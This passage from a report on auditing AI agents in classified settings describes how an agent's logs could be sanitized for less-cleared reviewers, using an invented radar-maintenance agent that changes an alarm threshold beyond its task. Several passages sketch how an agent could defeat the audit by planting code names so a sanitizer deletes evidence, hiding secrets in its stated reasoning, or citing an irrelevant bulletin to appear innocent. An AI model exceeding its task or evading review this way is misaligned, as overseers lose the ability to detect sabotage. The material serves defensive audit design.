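These figures probably overstate how much generic labels would hurt an audit, because the labels failed partly for a mechanical reason that wouldn't affect an auditor. In a related test, the software typically couldn't match the file names that models returned to real files, so a model could understand the record and still fail. An auditor doesn't have to run anything. Labels with unique codes are a fairer comparison because software could restore the original values, but models still did badly with them. People may cope better than models with missing structure, but nobody seems to have tested human auditors this way. The tasks were also artificial, and Xia and Park did not test whether a determined attacker could work out the hidden values from context.

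SlotGuard also solves a practical problem with consistent placeholders, which is how to give a value the same label every time without making the label easy to decode. It computes an identifier from the value *v*, its type τ(*v*) and a secret key *k* that is new for each session:

identifier = HMAC<sub>*k*</sub>(τ(*v*) ‖ *v*)

HMAC is a standard function that scrambles its input using the key, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The same value gets the same identifier throughout a session and a different one in the next. The key is essential if there are few possible values, because with an unkeyed function a reader could run the name of every known radar site through it and look for a match.

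Consistent labels can still miss a secret that appears in pieces. All 200 split passwords and keys in Xia and Park's test remained recoverable under the simpler methods. SlotGuard caught them by keeping a map of how protected values relate across steps. Classified details could appear in pieces too, such as a site's name in one command and its radar model in another.

### Pseudonyms in audit logs

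Researchers on intrusion detection dealt with a similar problem more than two decades ago. Logs of what people do on a computer system help catch misuse, but they also let an employer monitor everyone. In *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, Biskup and Flegel proposed replacing the identities in these logs with pseudonyms that can be reversed only after the evidence of a violation passes a threshold. Flegel explains in *Evaluating a Pseudonymizer Using APES Basic Building Blocks* that analysts can detect suspected misuse in the pseudonymized log. They might see, for instance, that one unnamed user had tried to open forty forbidden files.

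This works because a reader can still link events after the names are removed. But each link also reveals more about the hidden person. *Privacy-Respecting Intrusion Detection* (Flegel, 2007) therefore keeps only the links needed to detect misuse. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues, 2019) also develops pseudonyms with limited links, and considers how to reconcile them with the need to re-identify people when investigating an incident.

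For agent records, the simplest way to apply this principle is to use new placeholders for every case. HOST-1 would then refer to one computer in the radar case and to an unrelated one in the next. But a reviewer wouldn't notice if an agent had raised alarms on the same radar three times in a month. When reviewers need to check for a pattern, the sanitizer could prepare the related cases together, using the same set of placeholders.

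The comparison with audit logs is limited because the action itself is partly secret in the radar case. In a log of forty forbidden files, pseudonyms can hide the user's name and leave the suspicious behavior visible, but they can't help a reviewer who needs to know whether 85 °C is too hot.

### Who should write and approve the record

Under the executive order, a person who summarizes or extracts classified information doesn't need the authority to make original classification decisions. Anyone who applies classification markings must be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier, and must be trained at least every two years. These rules were written for human classifiers, so if software proposes the markings, a person presumably still has to take responsibility for them.

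A trained sanitizer could omit the radar's temperature, but couldn't lower its classification so that the engineer may see it at the Secret level. Only certain officials can do that, such as the person who originally classified the information, a successor or supervisor with classification authority, or someone with written authority to declassify. Approval therefore requires checking both that nothing protected remains and that the sanitized record still represents the full one fairly. A security officer may be good at the first check but have little idea about the second.

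The order also bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The order appears to still be in force, since in August 2026 the Air Force described ACME as a way to manage its requirements, according to Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*.

The ban protects an audit less than it seems to, because it concerns the purpose of classifying something, which is hard to prove. The radar's temperatures are legitimately secret, and they stay secret even if hiding them also spares an office embarrassment. The ban also doesn't clearly cover a sanitizer who leaves out an embarrassing but unclassified detail. An audit scheme would need its own rule that a sanitizer may remove only what the guide protects and must cite the relevant entry for each removal.

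Authorized holders of information who think its classification is wrong can challenge it before an impartial official or panel, and the order forbids retribution against them. The cooling engineer could probably challenge a marking on the sanitized record, but someone with access to the full record would have to challenge the markings on the parts that the sanitizer withheld.

Even if the agent under review can't write its own sanitized record, it could manipulate a sanitizer that someone else controls. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem as "robust declassification", a property that Zdancewic and Myers (2001) introduced in *Robust Declassification*. A system has this property if an attacker can't affect what information it releases or whether it releases any.

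*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) illustrates robust declassification with a short program that copies the secret *z* into the public variable *y* if *x* is true. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program releases the secret, and an attacker who can change *z*, perhaps by copying a different secret into it, controls what the program releases. The release is robust only if the attacker can change neither *x* nor *z*.

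An agent might be able to make a sanitizer delete evidence or leak secrets. Suppose it put the radar's secret code name into the name of the script that changes the alarm. A sanitizer that deletes any line containing the code name would then delete the evidence. The agent could also hide a secret in the phrasing of its stated reasoning, and the sanitizer might let it through to the lower network. There is no public evidence of agents on defense networks doing either, but a scheme for detecting sabotage has to allow for the possibility. One defense is to decide in advance how to treat each kind of entry, so that a placeholder replaces a protected word and the rest of the command always stays.

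Full robustness isn't possible, because the agent chose the commands that the reviewers need to see. For systems that can't completely exclude untrusted data, Myers and colleagues offer a weaker standard, "qualified robustness", which requires the programmer to state where the system accepts such data as trustworthy. In an audit, a person could check the agent's stated reasoning against the log before accepting it into the sanitized record. Robustness also doesn't guarantee a safe release, since a sanitizer that nobody has manipulated can still reveal a secret through a bad rule.

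Software that the agent can't influence could reasonably draft the sanitized record, preferably using a model from a different developer, because a copy of the agent's own model might share the agent's blind spots or be lenient toward it. A fully cleared person outside the unit that runs the agent would then compare the draft with the full record, and an official with authority over the information would approve any downgrading. This division of work is an inference from the classification rules and the research on robust declassification, and no published scheme appears to work this way. It would also use some of the cleared staff time that sanitizing is supposed to save.

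### Moving the record to a lower network

Even an approved record can't simply go from a Top Secret network to a Secret one. The Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s, is a classic set of rules for keeping levels separate. It prevents a user or program from reading information above its level. Under another rule, commonly called "no write down", if a program can read one file and change another at the same time, the second file's level must be at least as high as the first's and include all the first file's compartments. Otherwise, a malicious program could copy a Top Secret file into a Secret one.

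The rule considers only labels, so it blocks a carefully sanitized record just as it blocks a stolen file. Some trusted person or component therefore needs an exemption. A system could also follow the rule and still protect nothing if it let anyone relabel a Top Secret file as Secret, so the decision to lower a label needs its own controls.

In practice, the exemption often belongs to a filtering gateway between the networks, known as a guard or cross-domain solution. The gateway can check that a file has an approved format and a marking that permits release, search for forbidden words, and strip hidden data such as an author's name or earlier drafts. If an agent's log has a fixed format, the gateway could reject any host name that isn't HOST followed by a number.

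Filters are much worse at free text. One that blocks "Harrow Point" would probably let through "the northernmost of the three new sites", which could be just as revealing. So a person needs to read free text before it leaves the higher network. That person should approve the exact file that will cross, and the gateway should verify that the file hasn't changed since approval. The need for human review is another reason to keep summaries short.

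The requirements for these systems may change. In June 2026, President Trump re-established a committee, headed by the NSA director, that can issue binding security directives for systems that handle classified information, according to *Trump signs new order establishing cybersecurity principles for US national security systems* (Hernandez, 2026).

### The radar record before and after

The table shows how the radar agent's record might look after these steps. All the details are invented, including the supplier, Norvane.

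| Part | Full record, Top Secret | Sanitized record, Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Clear the open maintenance orders for the RX-40 at Harrow Point before the mission on March 14. | Clear the open maintenance orders for the MODEL-1 radar at SITE-1 before DATE-1. |
| Step 1 | `list_orders --host harrow-rx40` Result: 14 open orders | `list_orders --host HOST-1` Result: 14 open orders |
| Step 2 | `open /suppliers/norvane/rx40/bulletin_227.pdf` Result: full text of the bulletin, including the models it covers | `open /suppliers/SUPPLIER-1/MODEL-1/BULLETIN-1.pdf` Result: text of a supplier's bulletin, removed |
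| Step 3 | `close_orders --host harrow-rx40 --all` Result: 14 orders closed | `close_orders --host HOST-1 --all` Result: 14 orders closed |
| Step 4, flagged | `set_alarm --host harrow-rx40 --sensor coolant_out --high 85` Result: threshold changed from 70 to 85 °C | `set_alarm --host HOST-1 --sensor coolant_out --high TEMP-2` Result: threshold changed from TEMP-1 to TEMP-2, an increase of 10 to 20 °C |
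| Time of step 4 | March 11, 02:14 | Less than a week before DATE-1 |
| Agent's stated reasoning | "Norvane bulletin 227 recommends 85 °C for the RX-40 to prevent false alarms." | The agent stated that BULLETIN-1 recommends TEMP-2 for MODEL-1 to prevent false alarms. |
| Reason for the flag | The task for Harrow Point did not include changing alarm thresholds. | The task did not include changing alarm thresholds. |

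The sanitizer deleted the text of the bulletin, generalized the size of the temperature change and the time of the command, reworded the agent's reasoning, and replaced most of the rest with placeholders. The sanitizer used no realistic substitutes, because nobody needs to run the commands and an invented temperature could mislead the engineer. A list matching each placeholder to its real value stays on the Top Secret network so a fully cleared reviewer can connect the engineer's comments to the actual radar.

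The AI researcher can see that the agent opened a bulletin before it changed the alarm, that it worked on only one computer, and that the change was outside its task. The engineer knows which sensor was involved and roughly how much the threshold rose. Neither can check whether the bulletin covers this radar or whether the new threshold is safe.

The approver might still object to some of what remains. The sensor's name implies that the radar uses liquid cooling, the number of open orders may be a clue to the radar's condition, and the range for the temperature increase narrows down the two thresholds. If the approver rejected the range, the result of step 4 would show only that the threshold rose, and the engineer couldn't tell a minor adjustment from one that effectively disabled the alarm.

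## How accurately people and language models sanitize

The sanitized radar record came from an imaginary sanitizer who made no mistakes. A real one may leave in a secret or remove a harmless fact that the reviewer needs, and trying to prevent one mistake tends to cause the other. Nobody appears to have published measurements of either mistake in AI agents' records. The closest evidence comes from emails, government documents, old diplomatic cables and personal data.

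### What RedacBench measures

In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested how well language models remove whatever a written policy protects, rather than a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. They chose 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 US government emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and 36 student essays. They wrote 187 security policies, ranging from narrow ones, such as one that protects instructors' names, to very broad ones, such as one that covers all sensitive military, governmental and diplomatic information. Classification guides are usually more specific than these broad policies, which might make a sanitizer's job easier.

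The test counts facts instead of words. A language model split each text into propositions, the smallest pieces of information that a reader could infer from it, and two people corrected the results. If an email mentions a meeting at a certain company, for example, one proposition might be that the writer works there. There are 8,053 propositions in all, and each is sensitive if it violates a policy. After a model has redacted a text, a second model judges which propositions a reader could still infer. This gives two scores:

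security = sensitive propositions removed ÷ all sensitive propositions

utility = harmless propositions kept ÷ all harmless propositions

A blank page would score 100% for security and 0% for utility, and an untouched text would score the reverse.

Jeon and colleagues compared two methods. In masking, the model blanks out words or phrases that violate the policy. In rewriting, it lists everything that violates the policy, then replaces those details with more general ones, such as "the employee" for a name. A second round applies the same steps to the rewritten text. The researchers also redacted the texts by hand, in three versions.

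| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, eleven models | 35.9–51.6% | 72.8–85.1% |
| One round of rewriting, eleven models | 46.5–72.3% | 48.7–75.2% |
| Two rounds of rewriting, eleven models | 57.4–80.9% | 37.6–64.8% |
| By hand, version 1 | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| By hand, version 2 | 69.8% | 66.0% |
| By hand, version 3 | 72.6% | 57.5% |

The eleven models were GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, two smaller versions of each, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, and two small Qwen3 models. All date from 2025 and are well behind today's best models.

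Masking left about half or more of the sensitive facts in place with every model tested. One Enron email recommends an employee, Patti Sullivan, for an award. The masked version removes her name but leaves in that she ran the scheduling group for two months, seven days a week, while a colleague was on leave. Anyone who worked there could probably identify her.

GPT-5-mini achieved the highest security, 80.9%, after two rounds of rewriting. It left in almost a fifth of the sensitive facts and lost more than three-fifths of the harmless ones.

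### Why more rewriting costs more facts

Further rounds of rewriting usually raise security and lower utility, because sensitive and harmless facts often share a sentence. In the email about Sullivan, her information was critical because of a pipeline explosion. GPT-4.1-mini's first rewrite changed the explosion to "operational challenges", which hides the event but also loses the reason her information mattered. The next round starts from that vaguer text, so the model can remove more but can't restore harmless facts it has already lost.

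GPT-4.1-mini's security score rose from 53.7% after one round to 75.2% after three, while its utility score fell from 68.3% to 47.0%. After seven rounds, it did slightly better than GPT-5 did after two. An agency that can run only a small model on a classified network could therefore make up for some of the model's weakness by running more rounds. This doesn't work for every model, since the security score of the even smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell slightly in the second round.

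A sanitizer also protects a text less well if it has to work in pieces. Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano each text a sentence or short paragraph at a time, and it had to redact each piece before seeing the next. Its security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, while its utility rose from 52.6% to 60.9%. The model let through details that looked harmless without the later passages. An agent's log also arrives one step at a time, so it is probably safer to sanitize the log after the agent has finished its task. That may not be possible if a reviewer has to decide whether to stop the agent.

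Rewriting can also add false information. Jeon and colleagues split GPT-4.1's rewritten texts into 4,460 propositions and found that the originals did not support 150 of them (3.36%). Some of these may be harmless substitutes, such as a made-up name, but at that rate a rewritten agent record with 30 statements would contain about one unsupported statement on average. A false statement such as "the agent checked the bulletin before changing the alarm" could change the reviewer's verdict. This is another reason to use free summary sparingly.

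### How far to trust the scores

The manual results suggest that current methods are far from the best possible. At 62.8% security, Jeon and colleagues kept 85.2% of the harmless facts, while models with similar security kept 53 to 60%. The gap narrows at higher security. Their most cautious version was about as secure as GPT-5's after one round and kept 57.5% of the harmless facts, compared with GPT-5's 48.7%. However, Jeon and colleagues designed the test and knew how it was scored, so an ordinary official would probably do worse.

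The absolute scores depend heavily on which model judges them. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini, which made errors on fewer than 3% of propositions in checks with known answers. GPT-5 was much stricter about what a reader could infer. When it judged the same masked texts, the security score rose from 36.4% to 86.6% and the utility score fell from 82.0% to 36.8%. The methods ranked in the same order under every judge, so the benchmark is useful for comparing them but not for predicting how many secrets would remain in a radar record, which also depends on what the reader already knows.

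More recent models do better on a simpler task. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tested 35 models on removing personal information from 200 documents. Scores run from 0 to 1. They rise when a model covers items that are always sensitive, such as passwords, and fall when it covers safe text. The strongest group of models, which included versions of Claude Opus and GPT with software tools, averaged 0.71. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, these models averaged 0.81 and the people averaged 0.77.

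This doesn't show that models are now better than people at deciding what is secret. The 85 human participants agreed with the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the always-sensitive items and 94.1% of the safe text, but on only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. Because people disagree about those items, finding them normally doesn't count toward the score. Classified facts are often sensitive only in context. For example, a temperature of 85 °C is harmless in a cookbook but secret in the radar's log.

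### How well people spot sensitive documents

Non-specialists struggle to recognize sensitive government documents, even after training. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) describes an experiment in which eight people received an hour's training, a manual and some practice documents. Each then judged 60 real government documents, a quarter of which contained personal information or information that could harm international relations.

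The participants judged 20 documents without help, 20 with predictions from a fairly accurate classifier, and 20 with predictions that were always right. The classifiers were simulations, so the experimenters could control their accuracy.

| Help | Sensitive documents found | Other documents cleared | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 68.3% | 151 |
| Classifier that finds 60% of sensitive documents and clears 80% of the rest | 57.5% | 80.0% | 260 |
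| Classifier that is always right | 85.0% | 77.5% | 244 |

Without help, the participants did no better than chance overall. With the imperfect classifier, they were almost as accurate as the classifier itself and worked 72% faster. They didn't know how accurate the predictions were, and every participant overruled the perfect classifier at least once.

At these speeds, a person would need about 66 minutes to check a 10,000-word agent log without help and about 38 minutes with the imperfect classifier. These times cover only a yes-or-no decision about each document. Finding and rewriting every protected detail would take longer, and a log full of commands is probably slower to read than a memo.

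Experienced reviewers disagree too. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the eight participants scored 0.41 when they worked without help. In earlier research by McDonald and colleagues, four expert reviewers who judged the same 50 documents scored only 0.44. The experiment graded its eight participants against expert judgments, so some of their "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements. If two approvers differ this much about an agent's record, what the less-cleared reviewer sees will depend partly on which approver handled it.

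### When a model's suggestion misleads a classifier

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) describes experiments by Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. The participants were derivative classifiers, technical experts who compare documents with a classification guide and whose job is the closest to a sanitizer's. In the first experiment, 14 of them judged paragraphs about a weapon system. Each paragraph came with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none.

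Correct suggestions made the experts more accurate. But when a machine-learning model wrongly labeled a classified paragraph "unclassified" and displayed the terms behind its decision, the experts' accuracy on classified paragraphs was 25% lower than without suggestions. Wrong labels from a second system, which showed no such terms in these cases, had no clear effect. Seeing the terms seems to have made the wrong label more convincing.

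In the second experiment, seven experts read full documents of up to 113 pages and could consult an interactive guide. For classified documents, correct suggestions doubled their accuracy and cut their time by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, but an experiment with so few people could easily have missed one. The experts were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. Sandia published only the relative changes and withheld the accuracy figures for security reasons.

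These results suggest a drawback to sanitizing models that explain themselves, such as the one Arunagiri and colleagues trained. The explanations may make an approver less alert to what the model missed. An approver could avoid this by marking the protected facts in a sample of records before seeing the model's version. This would take up some of the time the model saves, but also show how often the model misses something.

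### The State Department's declassification model

The State Department has used a model to help decide which records to declassify. Under Executive Order 13526, classified records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless a review exempts them. The department trained the model on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. On more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model's decisions matched people's 97 to 99% of the time, and the project took five data scientists three months, according to *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records*, a FedScoop article by members of the team.

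*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes the department's use of the model on cables from 1998. The model scored each cable from 0, for a likely declassification, to 1, for a likely exemption. It made provisional decisions on cables near either end of the scale and left the rest to people. At first it was confident in its predictions for 61% of the cables. This rose to 92% after reviewers checked a random 2.5% of its predictions and the team retrained it. People decided 20% of the cables, including every one that the model marked for exemption. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), and the department intended to keep people involved permanently.

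The overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the department declassified 98% of the 1998 cables. A program that declassified every cable without reading it would have matched 98% of the final decisions. A better measure is how many exempt cables the model missed. In the second quality check, reviewers disagreed with 0.5% of the model's declassifications. If that rate held for the 80% of cables that only the model decided, it wrongly released about 0.4% of all cables, in addition to the 2% that the department exempted. The model would then have missed about one in six of the cables that needed protection. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and reviewers found a much lower error rate, 0.1%, in their first check.

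In the same checks, reviewers agreed with 86.9% of the model's exemptions in the first round but only 58.1% in the second, when the team expected 85%. The team traced the drop to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and corrected them. An audit scheme could also compare its approvers' decisions with a model's to detect when approvers have begun to apply the rules differently.

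Sanitizing an agent's record is harder than the department's task, in which the model decided only whether to declassify a whole cable and redaction was rare. The cables were also 25 years old, whereas the radar's next mission is days away. The American Historical Association points out that even an old cable's sensitivity depends on present security concerns as well as its original context, so past decisions can mislead a model.

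The State Department's way of dividing the work may still be useful. Most of an agent's log is routine, so a model could handle the familiar entries and pass the doubtful ones to a cleared person. Whoever runs the process would have to check a sample of the entries that the model marks as safe, because those would contain any secrets it missed.

### Testing whether a record can still answer questions

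A sanitized text can resemble the original and still be of little use. Jeon and colleagues had a model rate how closely GPT-4.1's redacted texts matched the originals in meaning. Texts rewritten once scored slightly higher than masked texts (80.2 against 77.5), even though they kept only 55.1% of the harmless facts, compared with 82.0% for the masked texts. Apparently, a fluent paraphrase can seem faithful even when it omits many details.

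It is better to ask questions that the reader needs to answer and see whether the sanitized text still supports the answers. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, use this method for a system that removes personal details from a request, such as a patient's question, before sending it to a more powerful model elsewhere. They measure utility in four steps:

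1. Write questions that matter to the task, based on the original text.
2. Have a model answer them from the original.
3. Have the same model answer them from the sanitized text.
4. Score each new answer against the old one: 1 if it agrees, 0.5 if it partly agrees, 0.25 if the model can't tell, and 0 if it is wrong.

In an early version of the system, 159 of the 160 sanitized texts still contained protected details, about three each. The model was using these details to answer the questions, and the utility, which is the average score, was about 0.97. Once Hu and colleagues deleted every remaining copy of these details, the utility fell to zero. This was a worst case, because they had deliberately made nearly every question depend on a protected detail. It shows why a test has to measure secrecy and usefulness on the same final text.

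The scoring was also too harsh on general answers, since "in their sixties" doesn't match "67". Hu and colleagues therefore asked a model whether each sanitized text would still support essentially the same useful advice. Texts with generalized details scored 0.431 and texts with placeholders scored 0.228, and neither kind contained any of the protected details word for word. Two members of the research team ranked the methods in the same order. For an audit, this favors writing "an increase of 10 to 20 °C" over using the placeholders TEMP-1 and TEMP-2, if the approver allows it.

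Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on what any sanitizer can achieve. In a simplified form that ignores the reader's outside knowledge, it is:

I(D; T) ≤ I(D; S) + I(X; T | S)

Here X is the original text, D the sanitized text, S the secrets and T whatever the reader needs to know. I(D; T) measures how much D reveals about T. The last term is how much the original reveals about T to someone who already knows the secrets. Suppose the cooling engineer needs to know whether the new threshold exceeds the radar's safe limit. The answer depends entirely on secret temperatures, so the last term is zero, and a sanitized record that reveals nothing about those temperatures can't help the engineer answer the question. If the engineer instead needs to know whether the agent's task included changing alarms, the answer doesn't depend on a secret, so a good sanitizer can preserve it completely.

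When only some of the protected details mattered to the task, Hu and colleagues' system could release 67.5% of texts automatically and would send the rest to a person. The rate was 100% for banking questions but 47% for medical ones, because it is hard to give advice about an illness without naming it. Agent records would probably vary in the same way. A reviewer may be able to judge an unauthorized file transfer without knowing what was in the file, but can't tell whether a temperature is acceptable without knowing the limit.

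The wording of a test can matter as much as the sanitizer. The system's own local model approved 70 texts from which two stronger models could still extract 43 to 49% of the protected details. The local model had answered "unknown" when told to act as an attacker, but it found nearly all the leftover details when asked to list them. The second wording reduced the share of texts that passed from 43.8% to 5.0%.

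A test for agent records could follow the same steps with people as the readers. Fully cleared reviewers would answer audit questions from the full record, and different people would answer the same questions from the sanitized one. Someone other than the sanitizer should write the questions beforehand, because otherwise the questions may favor whatever the sanitizer kept. The records should include planted sabotage and honest errors, because fully cleared reviewers can also be wrong.

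An average score could hide the most important failures. Suppose a good reviewer of the sanitized radar record is asked whether the task included the alarm change, whether the agent opened the bulletin first, whether it worked on any other computer, whether the bulletin covers this radar and whether the new threshold is safe. The reviewer could answer the first three questions but would have to reply "can't tell" to the other two. That earns 0.7 under Hu and colleagues' scoring, which seems respectable, but the two missing answers are the ones that would settle whether the change was dangerous.

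The test should therefore report the final verdict separately, and count wrong verdicts separately from "can't tell", because a reviewer who can't tell will escalate the case, while one who wrongly clears sabotage will close it. It should also report results for sabotage on its own, since a reviewer who approves everything would look accurate if nearly all the records were harmless, as with the State Department's cables. Measuring how often reviewers miss sabotage requires a fair number of planted cases. Even if they caught it in all 60 planted records, the true miss rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

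## What reviewers cannot recognize without context

A reviewer judges an agent's action by comparing it with a reference point, such as the agent's instructions or the limits of the system it changed. The reviewer can still do this after sanitizing only if the record keeps enough detail about both the action and the reference point. That is why the cooling engineer can tell that nobody asked for the alarm change, but not whether it is dangerous.

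Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how well people audit sanitized agent records, so it is unknown how much reviewers miss when context is removed. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, software and the wartime atomic bomb project. An auditor relies on at least five kinds of context: the purpose of the task, what is normal for the system, whether the agent's factual claims are true, when the action happened, and how it relates to other actions.

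### The purpose of the task

A sanitizer can usually hide the names in the agent's instructions and keep the rest, so a reviewer can check each command against them. This works best for rules that are the same on every system. For example, an agent assigned to close maintenance orders for a radar has no reason to switch off its own logging, give itself new permissions or copy files to another network. An AI researcher with no radar experience could recognize any of these violations, even with the radar's name hidden.

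Reviewers can't always tell the purpose of an instruction, though. The radar agent was told to "clear" the open orders, and it closed all 14 with a single command. That was correct if the site's staff had already finished the repairs and the operator wanted tidy paperwork. If some repairs were still outstanding, the agent hid them days before a mission, which could be more dangerous than a raised alarm. Even the full record doesn't contain the operator's reason for assigning the task, so a fully cleared reviewer would also have to ask someone at the site.

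Programmers have the same difficulty even when nobody withholds anything from them. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied how Microsoft's programmers review changes to each other's code. They watched and interviewed 17 reviewers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. The main difficulty was understanding the change, and a senior developer and a tester both said the hardest part was finding out why the author had made it. Written descriptions often didn't explain enough. Reviewers also ran the code, emailed questions and, 20 to 40% of the time, talked to the author in person.

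Reviewers who don't understand a change seem to concentrate on trivial problems. In Bacchelli and Bird's study, 44% of both the managers and the programmers ranked finding defects as their top reason for code review. But only 14% of the 570 review comments concerned defects, mostly simple errors of logic, while twice as many suggested improvements such as more readable code. Five comments were about security. The programmers said that finding defects took more understanding than any other aim of code review, which Bacchelli and Bird think explains most of the gap. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

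People who review sanitized agent records could fall into the same habit, and a manager who counted their comments would think the review was working. But Bacchelli and Bird recorded what reviewers wrote and believed they needed, not how many defects they missed. The reviewers they studied could also question a colleague who normally had no reason to lie. An agent can answer questions too, but its answers might be false and would also need sanitizing.

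### What is normal and what is safe

The sanitized record shows that the alarm's threshold rose by 10 to 20 °C. "About 20%" would be a worse description because the percentage depends on the temperature scale. The real increase of 15 °C is 21% of the old setting in Celsius but 17% in Fahrenheit.

Neither the command nor the sanitized record shows whether 85 °C is a safe threshold, because each would be the same whatever temperature the cooling system can withstand. If the system can run at 95 °C without damage, the new threshold still leaves a margin of ten degrees. If its seals begin to fail at 80 °C, the alarm will sound only after the damage has started.

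The engineer's experience with other cooling systems helps a little, since it suggests how large a change people normally make to such an alarm. But it is a weak substitute for knowing this one. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which was typically deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. One programmer explained that judging a small change to unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change itself. The cooling engineer can't read the surrounding material, because it is classified too.

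A history of the system's normal settings would be easier to interpret than a single number, but it may help less than expected. Radiologists often have a similar baseline in a patient's earlier scans. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, eight experienced readers looked at mammograms with and without earlier ones. For most types of lesion, the earlier images made no significant difference to accuracy. They did help with architectural distortions, where breast tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern. It makes sense that a baseline would help most when the warning sign is a departure from the usual.

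Baselines may even make reviewers miss more problems. In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, Trieu, Borecky and colleagues (2023) found that the share of cancers detected by 612 radiologists was 12.8% higher without earlier images than with earlier images from the same manufacturer's equipment. The study appears to compare different sets of patients, so the cancers without earlier images may have been easier to see. A baseline also shows only what was usual. If the radar's alarm had been set at 70 °C for ten years, the engineer would know that 85 °C was new but not whether it was dangerous. The old setting might have been the mistake that the supplier's bulletin corrected.

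### The hazard at Oak Ridge

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy kept a safety limit from the people who needed it. During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the atomic bomb that scientists were designing at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Army's policy was to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. According to Feynman, senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them didn't know what they were making.

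The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the risk of an explosion at Oak Ridge almost by accident. He had insisted on visiting because the staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong. There he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would and asked why not, and Segrè wondered whether it would explode.

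The Army had considered the danger but used the wrong limit. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective. According to Feynman, a hundredth of that much uranium could start a reaction in water that would kill people nearby.

The workers could see every tank and every step of the process, but even careful watching would not have revealed the problem, because they lacked a fact about physics to compare with what they saw. The cooling engineer is in a slightly better position, because a placeholder such as TEMP-2 shows that the record is missing a number, whereas the staff at Oak Ridge did not know that a limit existed.

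Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the danger. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* dates the visit to 1944. A colonel wanted him to tell the staff what to do without telling them why. Feynman replied that nobody could follow safety rules without understanding how they worked, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant unless its staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Once the staff understood the physics, they set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

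Feynman also said that work at Los Alamos itself sped up when people were told its purpose. A group of young technicians ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. The explanation can't account for the whole speedup, because the group had also changed leaders and begun to run several problems at once.

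These are one man's recollections, polished for an audience, and they concern people doing the work rather than people auditing it. In another of his stories, he even found a flaw by luck as an uninformed outsider. Engineers at Oak Ridge showed him the plans for the new plant, but he couldn't read the symbols. He pointed at one that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right. The cooling engineer could likewise ask whether TEMP-2 is above the radar's limit, and the question might be useful to someone who is allowed to know the answer.

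### Whether the cited facts are true

A reviewer can still catch an agent whose explanation contradicts the log. If the radar agent had cited a bulletin it never opened, or had opened BULLETIN-1 only after changing the alarm, the AI researcher would notice, because the placeholders are consistent.

But the bulletin's text is missing, so an agent could make itself look innocent by opening a real but irrelevant bulletin and misreporting what the bulletin recommended. Its sanitized record would look exactly like that of an agent that had followed good advice.

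### Timing and links to other actions

Sanitizing preserves the order of the agent's commands and the fact that it changed the alarm less than a week before DATE-1. Reviewers can therefore tell that any harm might come soon, but they may read too much into the date. The agent's task was to clear the maintenance orders before the mission. If the site always does its maintenance in the preceding week, nearly everything the agent does there will fall in that week, so the timing is no reason for suspicion. Reviewers who don't know the site's schedule may still find it suspicious, because an agent that changed alarms at random times of year would do so in the week before one particular mission only about 2% of the time.

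Other questions about timing depend on details that the sanitizer removed. The full record gives the time of the change as 02:14, but reviewers of the sanitized record can't even tell that it was night. Someone who knew the site and the time could say whether anybody was on duty, whether the radar was running, and whether a technician was due to inspect the cooling system in the morning.

Reviewers often need links between records to tell an error from sabotage, and those links disappear if every case has new placeholders. One raised alarm could easily be a mistake. An agent that raised alarms on three radars, each just before a mission, would be much harder to excuse. But if the same agent had applied the bulletin to forty radars, most of them with no missions planned, sabotage would look less likely.

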